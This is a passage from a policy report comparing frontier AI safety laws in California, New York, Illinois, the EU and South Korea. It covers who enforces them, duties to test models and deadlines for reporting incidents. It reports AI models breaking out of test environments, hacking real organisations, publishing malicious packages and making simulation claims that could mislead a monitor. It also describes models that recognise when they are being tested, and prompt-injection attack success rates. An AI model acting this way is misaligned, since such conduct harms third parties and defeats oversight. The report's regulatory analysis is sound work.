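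| What a federal standard can replace | Duties on incident reports | Duties on incident reports, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the standard requires audits |

California chose an office whose main work is preparing for fires, earthquakes and other disasters to receive reports about AI. The office cannot write detailed rules on what developers must do. Gluck found that earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General revise the definitions by regulation. Under the final act, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them, once a year from January 2027. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, California will need a new statute to cover those models.

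New York chose a financial regulator that already supervises banks and insurers and charges them for the cost. The regulator's new AI office can write rules and will recover its expenses from large developers in the same way. The legislature adapted the Californian text to an existing institution, as Berkowitz and colleagues would recommend. It cut back the duties in the statute but gave the agency power to demand more information, so New York's version provides more regulatory capacity than California's.

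Illinois copied the fees and registration from New York's law and the use of an emergency agency from California's. The combination makes some sense because the Illinois agency also handles nuclear safety and already collects fees from the state's reactor operators. But Illinois did not copy New York's general power to make rules, so its agency will have less authority to settle the matter when developers dispute what a clause means.

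None of these offices is strictly an independent regulator, because each belongs to an administration that answers to the governor. Enforcement is better protected from the governor's influence. Only the Attorney General can sue developers for the main penalties, and voters in all three states elect the Attorney General separately, so the officeholder does not usually owe the job to the governor.

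The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. A large developer that failed to register in New York for a full year would owe $365,000 in daily fines, plus any unpaid fees.

California's act imposes duties on smaller frontier developers but sets no fine for breaching them, and New York and Illinois copied both the duties and the gap. For example, a start-up with revenue of $200 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a basic report on the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so the start-up could hide an incident without risking the fine. Other statutes might apply, such as California's general law against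 unlawful business practices, but the acts themselves do little to enforce these duties.

### Who can sue

SB 1047 had the strongest liability provisions of these bills. It would have let California's Attorney General seek damages as well as fines, although it would have given members of the public no private right of action. SB 53 dropped the damages and does not mention private suits by victims. New York and Illinois expressly provided that nothing in their acts creates a private right of action.

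If a frontier model attacked a hospital in Albany without human direction and disabled its computer systems for a week, the hospital could not sue the developer under RAISE for failing to follow its safety framework. It could still sue for negligence, since all three acts preserve remedies under existing law, and it could cite the developer's failure to follow the framework as evidence of carelessness. It would have to find that evidence through litigation, because the reports that developers send to the state are exempt from public records requests. Because New York took away no right that victims already had, the hospital is better off than Asha, the Indian borrower, who may be unable to sue in the civil courts.

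Whistleblower protections differ by state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Employees can sue over retaliation, which is the act's strongest private remedy. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can award legal fees and order temporary relief, and judges must consider whether retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up.

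The whistleblower protection in California's frontier AI law covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who buys chips and sees a falsified safety test would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a journalist reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

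RAISE has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law already protects employees, and some contractors, who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law is a plausible substitute and may protect contractors better than California's rule does, but it does not require developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Illinois's whistleblower section, much like California's, bans retaliation and requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates, but it omits the rules on legal fees, burden of proof and temporary relief that help employees enforce the protections in court. The act does not list retaliation as a punishable violation, and its clause excluding private rights of action applies to the whole act. New York wrote that clause for a law without whistleblower provisions. In Illinois, it leaves the retaliation ban taken from California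 with no remedy of its own. The state's general Whistleblower Act still applies and may fill much of the gap, but an employee would have to meet that act's conditions.

### When a federal rule takes over

Each state prepared for the possibility that Congress or a federal agency would act. The Californian office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then no longer has to meet the state's reporting rules. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. New York and Illinois did not copy this exception.

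New York added a condition that developers using the federal route must send the state a copy of each report when they send it to the federal government, so the New York office would still learn what had happened.

In Illinois, a federal standard can stand in for the entire act only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats this requirement as a notable addition. A federal rule copied from California or New York, neither of which requires audits, therefore could not stand in for the Illinois act under this clause. Congress could still override all three laws by statute.

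These clauses resemble the EU's adequacy decisions in that one government accepts another's rules as good enough. But the EU must assess whether the foreign regulator is effective and whether people have redress. The states need to compare only the federal document's requirements and purpose, so guidance that no federal agency enforces could qualify. The drafters partly guarded against this by making a developer's breach of its chosen federal standard a violation of the state act, for which the state's Attorney General can sue.

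### California's first year

Of the three states, only California has a track record with its law, and that record is limited. Large developers have had to publish frameworks since January 2026. As of early December, there seems to have been no public enforcement action under the act. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and the state's annual summaries do not start until 2027.

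In the best-known test of SB 53, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho writes that the state concluded the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage usually falls outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. The legislature's late amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

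In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards instead of leaving them to each company. They would also require independent testing, expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether the recommendations become law.

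Two think tanks reviewed the laws this autumn, and both defended California's SB 53 as a starting point. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" whose main value is the evidence it will produce. The report concludes that California needs better institutions for evaluating models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. It also argues that early choices about which companies to cover, how much detail to require in frameworks and how to sort incident reports will shape the law for years. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Those moves bring some expertise into the state office, but they also show that regulators and developers recruit from the same small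 pool.

John Bailey reaches a similar view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from an institute that generally favours free markets suggests that the approach appeals to more than the Democratic politicians who enacted it, but it does not show that the disclosures have made any model safer.

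### The argument for identical laws

Developers were divided over SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes, according to the analysis. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal agreements or the EU's code of practice in place of separate state duties.

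Once California had passed its law, many companies had a reason to prefer that other states copy it rather than write their own. A developer can write one framework for all three states, as long as it meets the strictest wording. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that New York, by aligning its law with California's, had spared developers the extra burden that supporters of a federal override had predicted. After Illinois passed its law, Davis Wright Tremaine described the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", since the largest developers operate in all three states. This is the Brussels effect within one country, with both companies and legislatures spreading the rules.

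Uniformity has also made the laws easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, while stricter state bills have failed. SB 53's findings state that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Because companies already largely perform this duty, it needs little new capacity from the state and meets less resistance, which helps explain why other states copied it so readily.

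Copying a law also copies its mistakes. New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack, so a similar event in 2027 could go unreported in all three states. If California now rewrites its act, the other two will keep the old version until they amend theirs. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* makes a less persuasive objection to copying, warning that bad ideas are spreading through more than 1,500 state bills on AI. That warning is about state AI bills in general, and three nearly identical laws cost developers less than three different ones would.

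New York's office can at least ask for more information without waiting for its legislature. Illinois has to rely on its agency's recommendations, and the first are not due until January 2029.

When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the frontier model provisions of a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely track the three state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) considers the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws. If it passed in that form, California's approach could spread nationwide while the states lost much of their power to enforce or improve it.

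## Copying the duty to evaluate models

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they test their models for severe risks, but none sets a standard for the tests. The EU sets one in a voluntary code that supplements the AI Act. South Korea requires developers to assess risks and send the results to a ministry, but its Act does not specify how good the assessment must be.

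### The wording of each duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols existed when the EU adopted the Act, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Developers do not have to sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

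In that chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". They must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An appendix, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns "state of the art" into conditions an outsider can check. It suggests qualifications for evaluators, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, and at least 20 working days for most tests. Evaluators must also use tools, extra training or better prompts to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They must match the elicitation efforts of people likely to misuse the model.

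Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, illustrates the second exception with a company that releases three sizes of a model together and does most of the safety work on the largest.

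The American duty concerns a document called the safety framework. California's statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" matters such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of third parties to assess risks. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments under the framework and their results. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duties but requires a description "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly went back to California's wording and added that the summaries must be machine-readable, to make developers' claims easier to verify. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test, so it is unclear how much testing a developer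 must do.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further and required developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

According to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a developer to "find, assess and reduce" risks (translated). The Act leaves the detailed methods to the ministry.

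| Question | EU AI Act and code | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | The developer, within the code's standard | The developer | The developer, within any methods the ministry sets |
| Who runs them? | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The developer |
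| What result has consequences? | A risk above the developer's own limits bars release | Only a result to which the developer's framework attaches consequences | No set result, but the developer must reduce the risks it finds |
| Who sees the results? | The AI Office in detail, and usually the public in summary | The public in summary | The ministry |
| Can anyone order a repeat? | Not expressly, but the Commission can test the model itself | No | Probably, through a corrective order |

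### Testing to a standard and describing one's own tests

Under either kind of duty, a developer may produce a long document about testing, but officials have different grounds for objecting to it. An EU official can find a test inadequate by comparing it with the work of the best evaluators, even if the developer did exactly what it had planned. An official in California can only compare what the developer did with what it had promised, so a developer that promised little can comply by doing little.

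The duty to describe is also much easier to copy. New York copied California's clause with a few words changed, and its new office does not need anyone who can assess a virology test. If New York had copied the European standard, the office would have had to judge what was state of the art for each risk and revise that judgment as methods improved.

In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the legal scholars Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with binding law surrounding softer technical standards, and judge it poorly designed for other countries to copy. Article 55 has the same weakness as the Act's rules on high-risk systems, because a country that copied the phrase "state of the art" would still lack the code of practice that explains it.

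The European standard still leaves each signatory to define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. The signatory must allow a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model, and it may not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. However, no official approves the limits beforehand. An American developer can make the same promise in its framework, and the state can sue if the developer breaks it.

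European rules could enter American law through developers' own safety frameworks. CSET suggested that the code might shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI systems, draws mainly on the code and secondarily on SB 53. If a developer adopted such a document as the framework SB 53 requires, California's Attorney General could enforce a promise in it to test to the European standard.

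### What an authority could do about a weak test

Suppose a developer covered by all these laws wants to know whether its new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It tests the version it is about to release, which it has trained to refuse such requests, by asking 100 multiple-choice questions once each. The model refuses 60 questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. The developer counts refusals as wrong answers, records a score of 30%, and releases the model because the score is below its 50% threshold for concern. But the model was right on 75% of the questions it answered. If someone removed the refusals with a little extra training, the score might well pass the threshold.

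If the developer had signed the EU code, this test would breach it, because the developer did not try to elicit the model's abilities as a determined misuser would. The AI Office would have a good chance of noticing, because signatories must send it a report that explains how they elicited the model's abilities and includes at least five random samples from each evaluation. With 60 refusals in 100 answers, the chance that five random samples would contain no refusals is less than 1%.

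The AI Office could then ask for more samples. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If that test raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Breaking the rules on general-purpose models can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer's report isn't due until the day of release, so people could be using the model before any official has read about the test. The deadline can be up to 15 working days later if the AI Office has an interim report and believes the developer is acting in good faith.

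California could do much less. If the framework promised a set of questions and a threshold of 50%, the developer kept its promise. The Attorney General could sue if the framework had promised a test without refusals and the developer skipped it, or if the developer made a materially misleading statement about the risk. A claim that the model "cannot help" anyone grow a virus might qualify, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's office could use its rule-making power to ask for details such as the refusal rate. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether developers comply with the act, but a developer can comply while using a weak test.

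South Korea's ministry would receive the results and could probably order the developer to assess the risk properly. A developer that disobeyed would risk only the Act's small fine, and during the grace period the ministry would probably just offer advice.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one could not, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The dispute was therefore about what OpenAI had meant. If the law had stated a standard for the safeguards, an official could have asked whether they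 were good enough.

### Staff, methods and access

An authority can enforce a testing standard only if it employs people who recognise a poor test. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They had assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 developers. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years, which would leave few staff for each model unless the Commission raised the threshold.

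They recommended that the EU copy the recruitment methods of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023. The institute sends recruiters to California, pays technical staff far more than other government offices do, and has hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It has no regulation to enforce, so it relies on developers to give it access and to act on its findings. Britain therefore has the capacity to support an evaluation duty but hasn't imposed one, while California has imposed one without that capacity.

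South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a government-funded research institute, with about 30 staff planned. The AI Basic Act gives the Safety Institute a legal basis for studying risks and developing evaluation methods. Its researchers could help the ministry recognise a weak test, but the Act requires developers to send their results to the minister, not to the Safety Institute.

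Skilled evaluators also need access to the model. Outside testers often get less access than a company's own staff, which makes their tests weaker. If they can only type questions into the public version, they can't easily tell whether a missing answer reflects a gap in the model's information or a refusal. The EU code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning. After release, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. The American state laws only require a developer to report how far outsiders were involved, so it can lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

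Australia may try to create the duty to evaluate models and a regulator together. ZDNet Korea reported in November 2026 that the Australian government planned to require independent evaluations of frontier models and set up a dedicated regulator. The government has not decided which developers the law would cover or when it would start.

### What developers publish about their tests

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public frameworks and model reports of more than a dozen companies for passages matching the code's safety measures. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, so the code asks for many things that leading developers already say they do. The researchers did not assess whether the companies complied, and a matching passage does not prove that a company follows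 the practice it describes.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a more demanding study published in December 2025 by some of the same researchers, gave much less encouraging results. It graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Together, the two studies suggest that many developers write something about each topic but few commit to much. Writing something about each topic would be enough to comply with a law that requires only a description.

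Reports on individual models are also uneven. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight developers with the code's rules on outside evaluators, and the institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) did the same for elicitation. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second comparison noted flexible limits on how much text the model could produce in cybersecurity tests, and some weapons-related results in which the model had five attempts at a task. Such details let readers judge how hard the testers tried. The July 2025 edition of the institute's safety index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities that could enable large-scale harm such as bioterrorism. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticized many published model reports for leaving out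 safety evaluations entirely.

All of this research came before California's law and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. It provides a baseline for later studies but cannot show whether either law has improved testing.

### How far test results can be trusted

A low score may mean that a model is safe or that its testers did not try hard enough. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute studied whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute's testers then developed new attacks against the same model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. A developer that had tried only the existing attacks could have honestly reported the 11% figure under any of the state laws.

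Models can also notice that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them to tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Signatories to the EU code commit to minimising the risk of such deception, but nobody has a reliable way to rule it out.

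High scores can mislead too, because a model that passes a written biology exam may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Regulators therefore need both the scores and an account of how the developer ran its tests. The EU's AI Office receives that information routinely. The state laws require only summaries, from which a developer can redact trade secrets and security details.

### The case for flexible duties

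Supporters of California's approach argue that rigid testing rules would quickly go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the "trust but verify" principle behind SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues defend the principle by arguing that developers hold much of the technical expertise and that governments face a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

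This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute. If a 2023 law had required a fixed set of exam questions, officials would learn little about today's AI agents from the results. But the EU code doesn't prescribe particular tests either. Its standard changes as the field does, and signatories must update their reports if better methods cast serious doubt on earlier results. The drawback is that developers cannot be sure in advance what the AI Office will accept, and its officials may judge badly. A receiving country with few experts might reasonably choose a modest duty because it could not enforce an ambitious one.

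*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". It notes that several companies had reported a higher risk that their own models could enable biological threats, or had found people using those models for cyberattacks. The defence by Ziosi and colleagues also depends on government bodies that can verify what companies claim. California can check whether a developer kept its promises, but it has no power under SB 53 to test a model or order a new test. Newsom's November recommendations would fill part of that gap if they became law.

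## Copying the duty to report incidents

Tests will miss some dangers, so the laws on frontier AI also require developers to report serious incidents to the government. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data leak has spread to privacy laws across Asia, and the same figure appears in the AI laws of New York and Illinois.

### The deadlines compared

The table covers the GDPR, four Asian privacy laws, the three American state laws on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

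| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline and recipient | Emergency deadline | Secrecy and publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Becoming aware of a leak, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, to the data protection authority | None | Officials are bound to secrecy; the company tells the people affected if the risk is high |
| India, from May 2027 | Becoming aware of any leak | First notice without delay and details within 72 hours, to the Data Protection Board | None | The company tells everyone affected |
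| Indonesia | A failure to protect personal data | 72 hours, to the people affected and an authority that does not yet exist | None | In some cases the company must also tell the public |
| Vietnam | Detecting a serious violation | 72 hours, to the Ministry of Public Security | None | No general duty to tell the people affected |
| South Korea's privacy law | Learning of a leak that involves hacking, sensitive data or at least 1,000 people | 72 hours, to the privacy regulator or the state internet security agency | None | The company tells the people affected within 72 hours |
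| California | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, to the AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | Exempt from public records requests; the office may share reports with other government bodies |
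| Illinois, from January 2027 | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours, to the emergency agency and the Attorney General | Same as California | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Becoming aware that the model was involved in a serious incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, to the AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The AI Office must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

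Laws with the same deadline can still differ on who must be told, what they must be told, and when the period starts. India's rules require companies to notify the Board and the people affected without delay, then send the Board a detailed report within 72 hours. World Law Group instead describes 72 hours as the deadline for notifying both. Indian companies must also report many cyber incidents to the national cybersecurity agency within six hours. Singapore allows three calendar days, but the period begins only when the company has assessed the leak and decided that it must report it. Japan's regulator expects a first report within three to five days and a full one within 30 days in most cases.

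The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer finds odd records on 1 March, has good reason by 3 March to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and confirms it on 10 March. In Illinois the report would be due on 6 March. California's statute requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" the incident but does not define the word. If discovery means confirmation, the California report would be due on 25 March.

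### Where the 72 hours came from

The European deadline of 72 hours was a compromise. The Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR gave companies 24 hours, and the negotiators lengthened it. The Commission has since proposed 96 hours, and a duty to report only high-risk leaks, in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now under negotiation. If the EU adopts that change, several Asian countries will have a stricter deadline than the law they copied it from.

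The link from Europe to Indonesia is well documented, since Penasthika traces much of Indonesia's law to the GDPR. Illinois's borrowing from New York and California is also documented. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, told the television station WAND that its provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California". Illinois took the 24-hour emergency rule from California and the 72-hour rule from New York. California's emergency rule was a fairly late addition, which State Assembly staff listed among the amendments of July 2025.

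There is no comparable evidence that New York took its 72 hours from the GDPR, and American law offers closer models. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. New York's first bill used the same phrase, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shows that the final act kept it. New York and Illinois therefore appear to have revived a rule that California had abandoned.

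New York's other trigger, 72 hours "from a determination" that an incident has occurred, matches a cybersecurity rule that the Department of Financial Services has applied to banks and insurers since 2017. Legislators probably borrowed that wording when they chose the department to receive AI incident reports. A 2022 federal law also gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a cyber incident, starting when they reasonably believe one has occurred. The GDPR may have helped make the 72-hour deadline familiar in the United States, but nobody seems to have shown that it influenced the New York bill.

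The EU code's reporting periods of two, ten and fifteen days also appear in the AI Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems, and appeared earlier in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. This fits the AI Act's origins in product safety law. California's fifteen-day period matches the longest of these, but the match alone doesn't show that California copied it.

### What happened to breach notices in Europe

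DLA Piper's January 2026 survey found that European companies had sent an average of 443 notices a day over the previous year, or about 160,000 in all, up 22% from the year before. The increase may mean more leaks, better detection or more willingness to report.

Early figures suggest that many companies were not reporting breaches. By January 2020, twenty months after the GDPR took effect, the same law firm had counted 40,647 notices in the Netherlands and 1,886 in Italy, which has more than three times as many people. Dutch organisations had therefore sent about 75 times as many per head. Both countries were applying the same article of the regulation, so the gap must come from how they used it. A difference in carelessness is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A better explanation is that the Netherlands had required breach notices since 2016, so its companies were already used to sending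 them and its regulator already had a system for receiving them.

Many notices concern small mistakes. The Irish regulator received 7,781 valid notices in 2024, and about half involved letters or emails sent to the wrong person. Only a small fraction lead to a formal inquiry. The Commission wants to reduce this burden by limiting reports to high-risk leaks.

Regulators have punished companies for reporting late or badly. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a leak 22 days late, and the Irish one fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020, partly for missing the 72-hour deadline. A notice can also lead to a much larger case, though the Irish regulator took until December 2024 to fine Meta €251 million over a 2018 leak that affected about 3 million European accounts. Of the fine, €11 million was for an incomplete notice and poor records of the leak, and the rest was for weaknesses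 in the design of the service.

The best evidence on whether notification reduces harm comes from the United States, where states adopted breach laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using identity theft reported from 2002 to 2009, and estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) covers 2005 to 2017 and also finds only a slight reduction. It adds that security specialists could learn from the notices when attorneys general published them.

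These modest benefits may not carry over to AI laws. American breach laws require companies to tell customers about a breach, so customers can cancel a card or watch their accounts, and the prospect of bad publicity gives companies a reason to improve their security. The state AI laws copied the deadline and the report to an official, but they don't require companies to notify the people or businesses harmed by a model. A confidential report can reduce harm only if the official who receives it does something useful with it.

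### Anthropic's test incidents

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest was from April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

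In the most serious incident, the model obtained several hundred rows of live data from a database. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations concerned. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

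The search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had mainly blamed operational mistakes and accepted the models' claim that they had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly.

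According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, reported a separate case on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which it had intentionally been given internet access.

### Whether anyone had to report them

In California the answer is probably no. The state legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, caused by tampering with a model's weights or by loss of control over a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Such risks include cyberattacks carried out without human supervision, but the threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and nothing in Anthropic's account comes near that.

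The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, which points against a duty to report. But it also found that Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, and saw weak evidence that some of the claims did not match the model's internal state. A regulator could ask whether that counts as deception. It is unclear from the statute, and the developer makes the first judgement about its own model.

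The law covers more than news reports have suggested. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the category on deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. A test of hacking skill is not obviously that kind of evaluation, and if a model killed someone during any test, the developer would have to report it.

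If the incidents had met California's definition, Anthropic would have had until 7 or 8 August to report them to the Office of Emergency Services. The office would have had to review the report, but the act does not let it order Anthropic to change how it tests its models. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million if Anthropic had failed to report.

A similar event would probably fall outside the New York and Illinois laws too, but if it did qualify, the report would be due within 72 hours. Counting from 24 July, the deadline would have been 27 July, the day Anthropic contacted the victims. It would have been Sunday 26 July if the clock started with the first suspicious transcripts, although a suspicion may not amount to a reasonable belief.

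The EU code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, is more likely to cover such an event. It lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and would have required a first report to the AI Office by 28 or 29 July. But the code may not apply, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to property, and a few hundred rows of data may not be enough. The Act's duties also concern models on the EU market, and one of the models was an internal research model. If the code did apply, Anthropic would owe the AI Office regular updates and a final report. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August, before the deadline for reporting the fourth incident, which Anthropic found that month.

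Privacy law puts the duty to report on the database's owner instead. If the database held Europeans' personal data and the GDPR applied to its owner, the owner would have had to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of hearing from Anthropic, which meant by 30 July. The owner could meet that deadline only because Anthropic had chosen to tell it, which none of the three state AI laws would have required.

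Anthropic's July account does not mention a report to any public authority, so it is unclear whether any government was told before the public. According to KQED, OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack.

### What California's office has received

California has built the reporting channel its law requires. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers can report incidents and submit summaries of their internal risk assessments. Members of the public can also use it, so a hacked company could report an attack itself. But under the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public.

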